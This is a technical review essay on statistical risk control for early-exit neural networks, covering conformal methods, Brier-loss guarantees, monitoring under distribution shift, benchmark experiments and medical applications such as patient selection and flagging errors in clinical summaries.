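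Conformal prediction sets list labels without probabilities and include the true label in, say, 90% of cases. With 99 calibration photographs, the engineer records the probability the model gave to each photograph's true class and takes the tenth smallest as a cutoff. For a new photograph, the set contains every class whose probability is at least the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.10, the lesion with probabilities of 0.60 for mole, 0.35 for melanoma and 0.05 for keratosis gets the set "mole or melanoma".

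This guarantee needs no assumptions about the model and works even if the model's scores never repeat, because it only concerns how often the list contains the truth across all inputs. But the doctor learns only that melanoma is on the list, not whether its probability is 12% or 45%, so she can't compare that probability with her threshold for acting. Gupta and colleagues give the example of patients who each have a 50% chance of disease. A model can output exactly 0.50, but a 90% prediction set must contain both labels for at least 80% of the patients.

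### Small groups and large losses

Coverage and Brier risk are averages, so they can hide very bad results for a small group. Suppose 2% of a hospital's scans come from an old machine. There are two possible diagnoses, and on these scans the full model gives the correct one a probability of 0.90, while the early exit gives it 0.10. The Brier gap is 1.62 − 0.02 = 1.60. If the gap is 0.01 on all other scans, the performance gap risk is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1.60 ≈ 0.042. The threshold passes at a level of 0.05, although the early exit gives the wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.90 for every patient scanned on the old machine.

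Jazbec and colleagues suggest extending their work to control the tail of the loss, and point to quantile risk control, a method by Jake Snell and colleagues. It limits a high percentile of the loss, or an average over the worst cases, instead of the mean. The choice of percentile matters because the affected patients in the example make up only 2%. The 95th percentile of the gap is still 0.01, but the 99th is 1.60. The average over the worst 5% of patients is 0.65, which also shows the problem.

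Tail control needs more data because few calibration examples fall in the tail. To show with 90% confidence that the 99th percentile is below some limit, an engineer needs at least 230 examples, even if none of them exceeds the limit.

Group-wise control gives each group its own threshold and guarantee. With the scan and the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound, a level of 0.05 requires at least 94 calibration examples from each group, even if all their gaps are zero. The hospital would have to label about 4,700 randomly chosen scans to get 94 from the old machine, so it would do better to select scans from that machine deliberately. If the guarantees for ten groups must all hold with 90% probability, each group needs about 187 examples.

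Group-wise control also requires knowing a patient's group before the network selects an exit. Groups based on age or scanner type would work, but a group based on a rare tumour would not, because the network's task is to detect the tumour. Group-wise control also does not help with a group that nobody has thought of.

Making the groups ever smaller would eventually give each input its own guarantee. *ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that this is impossible for prediction sets with finite data and no assumptions, unless the sets may be trivially large. The reason is similar to the one for calibration, since the exact same input rarely occurs twice. For an early-exit network, the equivalent of a trivially large set would be running the full model every time.

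Their own method, rectified conformal risk control, aims for approximately equal risk across inputs. It works in three steps:

1. On one part of the labelled data, train a second model to predict the expected loss for a given input at each threshold.
2. For any risk budget, such as 0.05, give each input the lowest threshold at which its predicted loss is within the budget. An easy image might get 0.60 and a hard one 0.95.
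3. On the rest of the data, use ordinary conformal risk control to choose the budget.

The average guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, because step 3 uses real losses. But that model affects how evenly the method spreads the risk. In a test on colonoscopy images, Marcondes e Resende and colleagues aimed to miss 10% of polyp pixels on average. With a single threshold, the share missed rose sharply on difficult images, while their method kept it close to the target. Across eight settings, three of them synthetic, their method also had the lowest average risk in the worst-off group.

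The method assumes that each input's loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, but early-exit networks violate this assumption. The downward scan could replace step 3, starting from a budget of zero, where the network never exits early. With early exits, the second model must also run before the network can stop, which reduces the computation saved by stopping early.

*Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each prediction an upper bound on its loss. The method trains a model to predict the whole range of possible losses for an input, then corrects it on held-out data so that the true loss stays below the bound for, say, 95% of inputs. Users trust predictions whose bounds are within a tolerance and send the rest for review. The bound can reveal errors that an uncertainty estimate misses. In one of the paper's examples, a straight line fitted to curved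 data is badly wrong in a region where the outcomes vary little, and the loss bound is high there.

The guarantee is that at most 5% of all predictions are both trusted and worse than the tolerance. If the user trusts only 200 of 1,000 predictions, the guarantee still allows 50 bad ones, a quarter of those trusted. Barreto and colleagues say the share of bad predictions among trusted ones should be at most about 5% if there is enough data and the loss model is accurate. They also offer a stricter way to choose the cutoff, which controls that share directly with high probability. They tested the method on 13 regression tasks, so its value for classifiers is less certain.

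### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. This assumption can fail when hospitals buy new scanners, patients get older or cars enter new cities. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) adds that a useful model should itself change the world it measures. For instance, a sepsis alarm that prompts earlier treatment changes the later records of the patients it flags.

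The simplest distribution shift changes the mix of inputs but not the probability of each outcome for a given input. Suppose 10% of calibration patients are over 80, but 40% of the hospital's current patients are. If the average gap is 0.12 for those over 80 and 0.02 for everyone else, the calibration set gives a risk of 0.03, but the true risk is now 0.06. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each older calibration patient 40/10 = 4 times and each younger one 60/90 = 0.67 times. The weighted average is 0.06, which exceeds a level of 0.05 that the unweighted estimate would have met.

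This method needs no new outcome labels, because the engineer can estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. But with these weights, 1,000 calibration patients give an average only about as precise as 500 unweighted ones would. Gupta and colleagues prove a version for histogram binning whose worst-case margin grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weight. Here that ratio is 6, so the margin could be 36 times as large. Aldirawi and colleagues also use importance weighting to extend their conformal guarantee to distribution shifts.

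Weighting fails if the calibration set contains no patients of some new type, because there are no examples to weight. It also fails if patients with the same symptoms now have the disease more or less often than before, which comparing unlabelled inputs can't reveal.

Online updating drops the assumption about the type of shift and adjusts the threshold after each input. Timans and colleagues describe rolling risk control, a method by Shai Feldman and colleagues, which can be adapted to early exits with the rule

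new threshold = old threshold + γ × (loss − level)

where γ is a step size. Let the loss be 1 if the early label differs from the full model's and 0 otherwise, with a level of 0.05 and γ = 0.1. Each disagreement raises the threshold by 0.095 and each agreement lowers it by 0.005, so the threshold is steady when one label in 20 disagrees.

Timans and colleagues note that the method relies on a more cautious threshold having a lower risk. For early exits, a weaker condition is enough to limit the long-run average loss. When the threshold is above 1, the network never exits early, so the loss is zero and the threshold falls. This keeps the threshold from exceeding 1.095. Adding up the steps shows that the average loss over T inputs exceeds the level by at most (1.095 − starting threshold) / (γT). Starting from 0.80, that is about 0.003 after 1,000 inputs, whatever the shift.

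A good average over past answers doesn't make the next answer safe. After 100 agreements in a row, the threshold has fallen from 0.80 to 0.30. It then takes six disagreements in a row to bring it back above 0.80, and a car could crash before that happens.

Sequential monitoring keeps the threshold fixed and raises an alarm when the risk appears too high. Timans and colleagues use the same betting idea as the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound, but reverse the bets so that the capital grows when losses are high. The monitor starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 1 + s(L − level) after each input, where L is the loss and s the stake, and raises the alarm when the capital reaches 10. If the risk never exceeds the level, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how long the monitor runs.

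For example, with a level of 0.05 and a fixed stake of 2, each disagreement with the full model multiplies the capital by 2.9 and each agreement multiplies it by 0.9. If the share of disagreements jumps to 20% at the start, the alarm comes after roughly 20 inputs; if it rises only to 10%, the alarm takes roughly 200. A long safe period also delays detection because it shrinks the capital. After 100 inputs at the permitted 5%, the capital is typically about 0.01, and a jump to 20% then takes about 55 inputs to detect. The method allows the stake to change in response to past losses, which can reduce this delay.

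The monitor needs a loss with known bounds and feedback after each decision, but it requires no assumption about how the data shift. Timans and colleagues run one monitor for each candidate threshold and drop any threshold whose monitor raises an alarm. If no thresholds are left, the model itself needs updating. They warn that the false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a user who keeps switching among the remaining thresholds. The absence of an alarm may also mean only that there isn't enough evidence yet.

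Most of the extra computation in updating and monitoring goes to getting feedback. Comparing an early exit's label with the full model's requires running the full model, so exiting early saves no computation on that input. Checking a random 5% of inputs would preserve most of the savings, but a problem that takes 20 checks to detect would then last for about 400 inputs. These checks also can't detect a shift that causes the same errors in the early exit and the full model, as a new scanner might.

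Detecting that requires true labels, which may arrive late or not at all. A cancer that screening misses may be discovered only years later, and patients whom the model rates as healthy may never have the biopsy that would show that it was wrong.

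## Benchmark experiments with early-exit networks

Benchmarks avoid the problem of late or missing labels because every example is already labelled. An engineer can choose a threshold on some examples, test it on others and repeat with a new split. Jazbec and colleagues did this for photographs, street scenes, text and generated images, but they controlled the predictive distribution only for the photographs and street scenes.

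### Labels against distributions on ImageNet

The experiment tested four early-exit networks on photographs from ImageNet. MSDNet uses local image filters. L2W-DEN has a similar design but gives easy and hard examples different weights in training. DViT runs a series of transformers, each dividing the image into more patches than the one before. Dyn-Perc extracts features in one branch and classifies the image in another.

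For each network, Jazbec and colleagues chose a threshold on 100 or 1,000 calibration images, tested it on other images, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. They controlled the performance gap risk and the consistency risk, using the 0-1 loss for predicted labels and the Brier loss for predictive distributions. High-probability control allowed failure for up to 10% of calibration sets.

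The saving is the average percentage of layers that the network skips by exiting early. A network that stops after 7 of 10 layers on average saves 30%. The table gives the savings for the performance gap risk with high-probability control.

| Network | Calibration images | Labels, level 0.01 | Distribution, level 0.01 | Labels, level 0.05 | Distribution, level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.5 | 30.6 |
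| DViT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| L2W-DEN | 100 | 0 | 0 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| Dyn-Perc | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45.4 | 35.7 |
| MSDNet | 1,000 | 33.2 | 27.9 | 56.0 | 46.1 |
| DViT | 1,000 | 38.2 | 34.9 | 58.1 | 52.3 |
| L2W-DEN | 1,000 | 38.1 | 29.0 | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| Dyn-Perc | 1,000 | 42.2 | 49.9 | 63.8 | 62.5 |

With 100 images and a level of 0.05, protecting the distribution instead of the label lowers MSDNet's saving from 42.5% to 30.6% of its layers, so it runs about a fifth more layers. At a level of 0.01, no network saves anything with either loss, but with 1,000 images all four save at least 27%, even with the Brier loss. The larger sample also reduces the average difference in savings between the two losses at 0.05, from about 12 percentage points to about 7.

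Control in expectation saves more, though its guarantee rests on Proposition 1, whose proof has a gap. These are the average savings of the four networks, in percent, again for the performance gap risk:

| Calibration images | Level | Labels | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 46.5 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 61.4 | 51.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 64.0 | 56.1 |

### Why protecting the distribution saves less

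Part of the difference comes from the safety margin, which is larger for the Brier loss because its gaps have twice the range. For 100 measured gaps of zero, the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound is about 0.023 with the 0-1 loss and 0.047 with the Brier loss. Both bounds exceed 0.01, which explains the zeros in the first table. They are below 0.05, but the Brier bound is so close that even small positive gaps would push it over. With 1,000 images, the bounds fall to about 0.002 and 0.005.

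The margin can't fully explain the difference in savings between the two losses. With 1,000 images and a level of 0.05, conformal risk control accepts almost the same measured gap for both losses, yet MSDNet saves 62.6% with the 0-1 loss and 50.6% with the Brier loss.

The rest of the difference must come from the gaps themselves, probably because the Brier loss has a larger scale. When the full model is right with near certainty and the early exit is wrong with near certainty, the 0-1 loss increases by 1 and the Brier loss by almost 2. A level of 0.05 therefore permits five such errors per 100 images under label control but only two or three under distribution control. Because the same level is stricter for the Brier loss, the tables somewhat overstate how much is lost by protecting the distribution. A fairer comparison would set a Brier level of 0.10 against a label level of 0.05.

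Across both risks, both kinds of control, both levels and both sizes of calibration set, the Brier loss saves more than the 0-1 loss in 11 of the 56 comparisons in which at least one of them saves something. Eight of those 11 involve Dyn-Perc. For example, with 1,000 images, a level of 0.01 and high-probability control of the consistency risk, Dyn-Perc saves 50.3% with the Brier loss and 30.5% with the 0-1 loss.

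Jazbec and colleagues don't explain this, but a plausible reason is that the exits disagree mainly on near-ties, which the Brier loss penalizes much less than the 0-1 consistency loss does. If two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at the early exit and the reverse in the full model, the label changes and the 0-1 loss is 1, but the squared distance between the distributions is only 0.0008.

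Dyn-Perc's 31% saving under the Brier consistency risk looks like luck. With 100 images and a level of 0.01, conformal risk control accepts a Brier gap only if it is −0.0099 or lower, assuming the experiment used the paper's loss bound of 2. The true risk is a mean squared distance, so it can't be negative. Dyn-Perc's thresholds could therefore pass only because the labels drawn at random from the full model happened to favour the early exit. Computing the squared distance directly would remove both this source of luck and the saving.

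### What the experiments measured

Jazbec and colleagues measured the risk on the test images and the average exit layer. They report that the test risk stayed within the chosen level for every network, type of risk and level they tested. They averaged the test risks over the 100 splits, which is the right check for control in expectation. For high-probability control, a reader would also want to know in how many splits the risk exceeded the level.

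The average exit layer is only a rough measure of computation. DViT's later transformers process more patches than its earlier ones, so skipping them should save more computation than the number of skipped layers suggests. The appendix converts layers into arithmetic operations for the street-scene network, where the two measures nearly agree, but it doesn't do this for the ImageNet networks.

Jazbec and colleagues show that the predictive distribution can be controlled on ImageNet with an acceptable amount of computation, but they don't report a calibration error in the main text or the appendix. They also don't test whether using the probabilities leads to better decisions, since no experiment simulates a decision such as referring a patient or slowing a car.

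A single exit threshold also limits what the Brier loss can change. Either loss only sets this threshold, and a higher threshold makes the network run longer. For MSDNet with 1,000 images and high-probability control, the Brier loss at 0.05 gives a saving of 46.1%. Label control gives 56.0% at 0.05 and 33.2% at 0.01, so some label level in between would produce roughly the same behaviour. Using the Brier loss gives the engineer a way to choose the threshold and a guarantee about the distribution, which label control doesn't provide.

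A simple, direct test of the benefit would be to tune one threshold with each loss on the same images and compare the calibration error of the probabilities the user receives. One could also count how many images cross a fixed referral threshold when the network stops early.

### Summaries, answers and translations

Researchers first applied risk control to early exits in language models. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, which sets the number of layers to run separately for each token (a word or part of a word). The paper's main model has eight decoder layers, which produce the output text.

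In text generation, unlike in image classification, an early exit can leave later tokens without values they need, because each token draws on values computed for earlier tokens at the same layer. CALM copies the missing values from the layer where the earlier token exited. To test how much harm this does, Schuster and colleagues let the model stop at the first layer whose top choice matched the full model's. The model used 1.53 layers per token on average, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. Copying was therefore nearly harmless, and a perfect stopping rule could skip most of the computation.

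A wrong token early in a text can cause errors in the tokens that follow, so CALM can start with a strict threshold and relax it as the text grows. The guarantee applies to the whole text, and the loss is one minus a quality score. The user can limit either the difference from the full model's text or the extra loss measured against a human reference. These options resemble the consistency risk and the performance gap risk, but neither covers the predictive distribution.

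The table gives results for the second option, with a 5% chance of failure. The confidence score was the margin between the two most probable tokens.

| Task | Level | Layers per token, out of 8 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 0.02 | 3.75 | 1.96× |
| Summarising news | 0.05 | 1.73 | 3.53× |
| Translating English to French | 0.02 | 3.19 | 2.10× |
| Translating English to French | 0.05 | 1.96 | 2.73× |
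| Answering questions | 0.02 | 1.65 | 1.63× |
| Answering questions | 0.05 | 1.65 | 1.63× |

For the summaries, the decoder performed roughly twice as many arithmetic operations even though the model used fewer layers. To get the margin, CALM has to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary after each layer. Much of that work can run in parallel, so the text still appeared sooner, but a battery-powered device might gain nothing.

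Jazbec and colleagues repeated the summarising and question-answering experiments with a larger model of 770 million parameters. They used calibration sets of 100 and 1,000 examples, whereas CALM had used about 8,000. At the same risk level, their upper confidence bound let the model exit earlier than CALM's procedure did, most clearly with 100 examples. The tighter bound and the unclipped gaps probably explain this, as the comparison of the two procedures suggested. An extra experiment on the summaries supports the role of the unclipped gaps, since clipping them reduced the savings of their own methods too.

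Their translation experiment used speculative decoding instead of early exits. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them all in one pass. If the two models' distributions for a token differ by more than a threshold, the large model rejects the draft from that token on. Jazbec and colleagues tuned this threshold on 500 German–English examples. The threshold applies to the difference between distributions, but the loss they controlled was the drop in BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference translation. Their methods again ran faster than CALM's at the same risk level.

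The image-generation experiment used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. At each step the network could stop early if its average confidence over the pixels was high enough. The loss was LPIPS, which estimates how different the early-exit image and the full model's image look to a person. With 500 calibration examples, the measured risk stayed within the chosen level on pictures of faces and on small photographs of objects. Controlling this loss, too, limits changes to the output but not to the probabilities.

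### Thresholds that adapt during use

Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, object to using a fixed threshold because early exits can be confidently wrong and the data can change. In BERT-large, a language model with 24 layers, the fourth layer gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of examples from a two-class task.

The UAT method trains a small reliability function together with the exits. The function takes an exit's probabilities and outputs a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the chance that the exit's label is right. UAT multiplies this number by the confidence score, and the network exits if the product reaches the threshold. With a confidence of 0.95 and a reliability of 0.60, the product is 0.57, so at a threshold of 0.80 the network continues.

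UAT sets the threshold with a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options is best while using them. The options are ten candidate thresholds between 0.5 and 1. After each input, UAT computes a reward, which is the product at the exit minus a small penalty for every layer used. For the next input, it picks the candidate with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus that favors rarely tried candidates.

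The penalty per layer is the risk level divided by the number of layers. With a risk level of 0.01 and 24 layers, continuing from layer 6 to the end adds a penalty of 0.0075, so continuing is worthwhile only if it raises the product by more than that. This requires no labels while the system is in use.

With UAT, BERT-large ran 1.85 times as fast as the full model and scored slightly better on all six language tasks. The language model T5-large ran 2.10 times as fast and lost less than one point on each of six tasks. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images and writes captions, ran 1.72 times as fast. Its accuracy on visual questions fell from 81.8 to 81.1, but its score for dialogue about images fell from 45.9 to 42.9, a relative loss of 6.5%, which is well above the "< 2%" stated in the abstract.

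Bajpai and Hanawal also ran the method of Jazbec and colleagues as a competitor, which is the closest thing to an outside test of it. For summaries of chat dialogues at a risk level of 0.01, they report a risk of 4.2% for that method and 1.5% for UAT, and conclude that both exceeded the level. But these percentages are relative to the full model's ROUGE-L score. The competitor scored 46.79 and the full model 48.82, a difference of 2.03, or 4.2% of the full model's score. Risk control limits the absolute difference, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.020 for the competitor and 0.007 for UAT. UAT therefore met the level, and the competitor's risk was twice the level.

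The cause of that failure is uncertain. A correct implementation can always fall back on the full model, whose gap is zero, yet the competitor ran 1.68 times as fast as the full model. Bajpai and Hanawal mention that even a very high fixed threshold cost about two ROUGE-L points in their language models. If so, the highest threshold in their setup may not have been equivalent to running every layer. The calibration set could also have differed from the test data, either by chance or because the two came from different distributions. The experiment tested text quality, so it has no bearing on the Brier loss.

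UAT was tested on changing data by adding random noise to images and scoring the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match human-written captions.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Full model | UAT | Fixed threshold of Jazbec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145.8 | 142.9 | 140.3 |
| 0.1 | 142.5 | 139.7 | 134.3 |
| 0.5 | 133.2 | 130.5 | 126.4 |
| 1.0 | 128.6 | 125.5 | 116.9 |

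UAT stays about three points behind the full model throughout, while the fixed threshold falls from 5.5 points behind to 11.7. The contrast is weaker on BLEU, where light noise increases the shortfall from 0.7 to 1.8 for UAT and from 1.5 to 3.5 for the fixed threshold, and heavier noise adds little to either.

### What the guarantee for UAT assumes

Bajpai and Hanawal prove that, after enough inputs, UAT's average risk is at most the risk of the best candidate threshold plus the chosen level. The proof assumes the reliability number is close to the true probability that the label is right. Conformal risk control and upper confidence bounds don't need this assumption, because they measure the loss on labelled examples or on the full model's output.

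The training loss gives reason to doubt the assumption. It multiplies each example's ordinary loss by one plus the reliability number, and adds a penalty if too few examples have a reliability number of at least 0.5. Lowering an example's reliability number always reduces its weighted loss. Taken literally, the total loss is therefore smallest when the number is 0.5 on some of the easiest examples and 0 on the rest. These values rank examples by difficulty, which is useful for deciding when to stop, but they aren't probabilities.

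Multiplying by the confidence score is also questionable as a probability calculation. If an exit always outputs its most probable label and that label is right 90% of the time, the chance of a correct answer is 0.90, whatever the confidence score. Multiplying by a score of 0.90 would give 0.81 instead. The product works well as a stopping score in the experiments, but the risk computed from it is not the error rate.

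The proof also assumes that each threshold's average reward is fixed over time, so it doesn't cover the changing data that motivated the method. UAT doesn't use labels after deployment. If a new scanner makes both the exits and the reliability function wrong in the same way, the rewards stay high and give the bandit no signal to change the threshold. The good results on noisy images are evidence that the reliability function still works under that kind of noise, but other shifts would need their own tests.

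### Other ways of deciding when to stop

Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibration is the wrong target for deciding when to stop. They propose stopping at an exit if its label is right or if no later exit would get it right. They train a small network to predict whether this condition holds from the five largest probabilities at the current exit and the values at earlier exits. With this method and a quarter of the full computation, MSDNet labelled 73.3% of images correctly on a benchmark with 100 classes, compared with 71.9% after temperature scaling and 71.4% without any correction. The gains on two other networks were under one percentage point.

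The stopping score has a calibration error of 0.15, compared with 0.02 for temperature scaling. The higher error does no harm as long as nobody reads the score as the probability that the prediction is correct, since a high score can also mean that the network would get the input wrong at every exit. The exit can still give the user a separately calibrated distribution.

Such a score could be combined with risk control, which works with any score and threshold, though Kubaty and colleagues did not try this. The choice of loss would then matter a great deal. If no exit labels an image correctly, stopping early does not increase the 0-1 loss. But the early exit may assign a probability of 0.95 to a wrong class where the full model would have assigned it 0.40, and only a loss on the predictive distribution would reflect that difference.

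*SAFE-KD* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit the error rate among the images that each exit accepts. The limit is absolute, so an exit with a high error rate can't meet it just because the full model's error rate is also high, but it again applies to labels, not predictive distributions. The method sets each exit's threshold independently, so the error rate among the images that actually leave at an exit can exceed the limit. For example, if the second exit saw every image, it might accept 60 easy ones with no errors and 40 harder ones with four errors. Its error rate would be 4%, within a limit of 5%. But if the first exit has already taken the 60 easy images, only the 40 harder ones leave at the second exit, and their error rate is 10%.

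Researchers have also begun to apply risk control to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) and *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) consider reasoning under a limited computing budget, and *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) considers early exits for services that run such models. A loss on the predictive distribution would be harder to define for these models, because a free-text answer has no fixed list of alternatives. One could sample several answers and count how often each occurs, but this would use much of the computation saved by stopping early.

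There is little evidence on controlling the predictive distribution itself. The ImageNet and street-scene results come from one research team, and no known study independently replicates its Brier-loss experiments. Relevant results may exist for compressed models and for cascades, in which a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one.

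## Studies with patient data and clinicians

The benchmark experiments involved no patients or doctors. Medical researchers have applied risk control to patient records, scans and clinical notes, but they limited errors in selecting patients, marking areas of an image or issuing warnings about a text. None of these studies controls the Brier loss or any other loss on the predictive distribution, so they support distribution control in medicine only indirectly. Some of them show what happens when people act on a model's probabilities without checking them first.

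### Choosing low-risk cancer patients

A trial of gentler cancer treatment should enrol only patients who are likely to do well. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) gives the example of a trial that accepts at most a 10% risk of an adverse event within three months. A survival model estimates each patient's probability of staying free of the event, and the trial admits everyone whose probability reaches a threshold. The method selects patients so as to control the event rate among those admitted.

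They used the records of 7,000 US patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. Each record held 43 facts, such as smoking history, laboratory results and where the tumour had spread. In each of 100 random splits, they trained the survival model on 5,000 patients, chose the threshold on a calibration set of 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

Follow-up ended early for many patients, so nobody knows whether they later had the event. Sesia and Svetnik compensate by giving more weight to the events they observed. If a patient had an 80% chance of still being followed when her event happened, that event counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 events. The main version of their method also uses the survival model to estimate the missing outcomes.

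They compare three ways of setting the threshold, all meant to give control with high probability:

- The pointwise method checks the upper confidence bound at each threshold separately and picks the lowest threshold that passes, which may do so by luck.
- The uniform method uses wider bounds that hold at all thresholds at once.
- For Learn-then-Test, Sesia and Svetnik run the downward scan twice, starting at 0.90 and 0.95, and split the permitted 10% chance of failure between the two runs.

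A fourth method controls the false discovery rate, here the expected share of selected patients who have the event. For each new patient, it estimates roughly what share of the calibration patients looked at least as safe but had the event. If the method selects half of a group, and that share is 5% for the last patient selected, about 5/50 = 10% of the selected patients should have the event.

The table gives the average number of patients admitted out of 1,000, with the event rate among them in brackets. The lower rate is for the case where no patient who left the records early had the event, and the higher rate is for the case where all of them did.

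| Method | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the model's probabilities | 833 (9–12%) | 711 (11–15%) | 501 (17–24%) | 392 (23–34%) |
| False discovery rate | 874 (10–12%) | 570 (10–14%) | 140 (10–18%) | 17 (12–26%) |
| Pointwise | 788 (9–11%) | 446 (8–12%) | 76 (8–16%) | 5 (13–25%) |
| Learn-then-Test | 740 (8–11%) | 346 (8–12%) | 17 (9–17%) | 0 |
| Uniform | 705 (8–10%) | 195 (5–10%) | 9 (5–14%) | 2 (not reported) |

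The top row is the most relevant to the predictive distribution. In this row, the trial treats the model's probabilities as exact and admits the largest group whose average predicted chance of staying event-free is above 90%. With a model built from many decision trees, the event rate in that group at nine months was at least 23%, more than twice what the probabilities implied. With two other survival models, the same policy was too cautious and left out patients whom the trial could have admitted. As with ConvNeXt and the older image networks, the direction of the error was hard to predict.

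Sesia and Svetnik also simulated outcomes for the same patients, so they knew every event time. At three months, the pointwise method chose a threshold with a true event rate above 10% for about 19% of calibration sets, nearly twice the permitted share. Learn-then-Test and the uniform method did not exceed the permitted share.

Learn-then-Test usually admitted more patients than the uniform method, but it can stop too soon. At six months, it admitted patients in only 12% of the splits, averaging about 140 patients in those splits and 17 across all splits. The uniform method admitted patients in 29% of the splits, averaging about 30 patients in those splits.

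The method based on the false discovery rate selected the most patients among the four that used the calibration set, but its guarantee is weaker than it looks because an empty selection counts as an event rate of zero. Sesia and Svetnik give the example of a method that selects nobody in 90 of 100 groups of patients, and only patients who have the event in the other ten. Its false discovery rate is 10%, even though it never selects a patient without the event. They therefore let the method select patients only if it also does so in at least 90% of resampled versions of the group. This didn't fully solve the problem at nine months, where the method selected patients in 30% of the splits and their event rate was 12–26%. When few patients are likely to qualify, Sesia and Svetnik recommend control with high probability instead.

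None of these methods changes the probability predicted for an individual patient. A woman with a predicted 97% chance of staying event-free may really have an 80% chance, and the group can still meet the limit if the other patients are at lower risk. This error is acceptable when enrolling patients in a trial, but not when telling her what to expect.

### Marking polyps in colonoscopy images

Angelopoulos tested his stability theory on 1,798 colonoscopy images. A network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, a growth in the bowel that can become cancerous. A threshold turns these probabilities into a mask, the set of pixels labeled as polyp. The loss is the share of pixels in the mask that lie outside the polyp. He chose the threshold using 500 images.

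This loss can rise or fall as the threshold rises, so the original proof of conformal risk control doesn't cover it. Angelopoulos estimated the stability term β, the correction subtracted from the level, at 0.00007. The corrected and uncorrected rules gave almost identical results over 100 resamplings of the data, while Learn-then-Test was more conservative. The excess could be as high as 0.08 with 500 examples and 100 thresholds under the general formula of Aldirawi and colleagues, more than a thousand times Angelopoulos's estimate.

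The small value of β is plausible because the average loss changes smoothly with the threshold in these images. But he estimated β by resampling the calibration set, and he leaves the proof that this works to future research. The corrected rule therefore has strong experimental support here but not a complete guarantee.

False-discovery control also covers only one kind of error. If a polyp covers 1,000 pixels and the mask marks 200 of those pixels and no others, the loss is zero, although the mask misses 80% of the polyp. Missing part of a polyp may be the worse mistake for a doctor looking for cancer, and Marcondes e Resende and colleagues limited that error instead in their test on colonoscopy images.

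In another experiment, Angelopoulos used a loss that penalises both mistakes, defined as one minus the overlap between mask and polyp. The overlap is the number of pixels they share divided by the number in either. In the example, the overlap is 200/1,000, so the loss is 0.8. He minimised this loss instead of holding it below a chosen level, so the guarantee is only that the result is close to the best the network can do.

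Both experiments control labels, one for each pixel, and not the probabilities behind them.

### Flagging errors in medical summaries

Doctors increasingly use language models to summarise notes and conversations. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) controls two kinds of error in these summaries, hallucinations and omissions, by choosing which sentences to flag for a doctor. A hallucination is a statement that the source text doesn't support, and an omission is an important source sentence that the summary leaves out.

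A second language model rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). CARE flags the sentence if its average rating is at or below a threshold, which Bedi and colleagues set by conformal risk control. The loss is 1 if a document contains an unflagged hallucination and 0 otherwise.

A source sentence is flagged if the second model rates it as important enough and sufficiently absent from the summary. Bedi and colleagues chose the two thresholds by using Learn-then-Test on a grid of 441 pairs, starting with those that flag the most sentences. The loss is the share of a document's omissions that are not flagged. The researchers set both risk levels at 15%. The hallucination guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and the omission guarantee holds for 95% of them.

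The table gives averages over 100 random splits for five collections of documents.

| Source documents | Documents with an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Omissions left unflagged | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Notes from hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
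| Records for discharge summaries | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Every average risk is within 15%, but CARE flags many sentences in long documents. The discharge records contained about 359 sentences each, and CARE flagged 236 of them, so checking the flagged sentences may save a doctor little work compared with reading the whole record.

Some simpler methods did worse. When Bedi and colleagues controlled only the importance threshold and then added the other threshold without testing the two together, 19–50% of omissions went unflagged. Withholding an entire summary when the second model is unsure also controls the hallucination risk, but it rejected 28–84% of the summaries, including many without hallucinations.

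The guarantees depend on who decides what counts as an error. Another language model, GPT-5, labelled the calibration set. Two clinicians then labelled 46 documents, and CARE flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinated sentences they identified. In the doctor–patient conversations, CARE left unflagged 6.7% of the omissions identified by one clinician and 21.0% of those identified by the other. Neither figure is precise because there were only 15 conversations, but the difference resembles the effect of switching between definitions of sepsis.

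Three clinicians also reviewed summaries in a small randomised experiment, 37 times with CARE's flags and 38 times without. They highlighted important content missing from the summary and then edited the summary. The flags and the clinicians together found 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians working alone. Average review times were almost equal, at 11.3 and 11.4 minutes.

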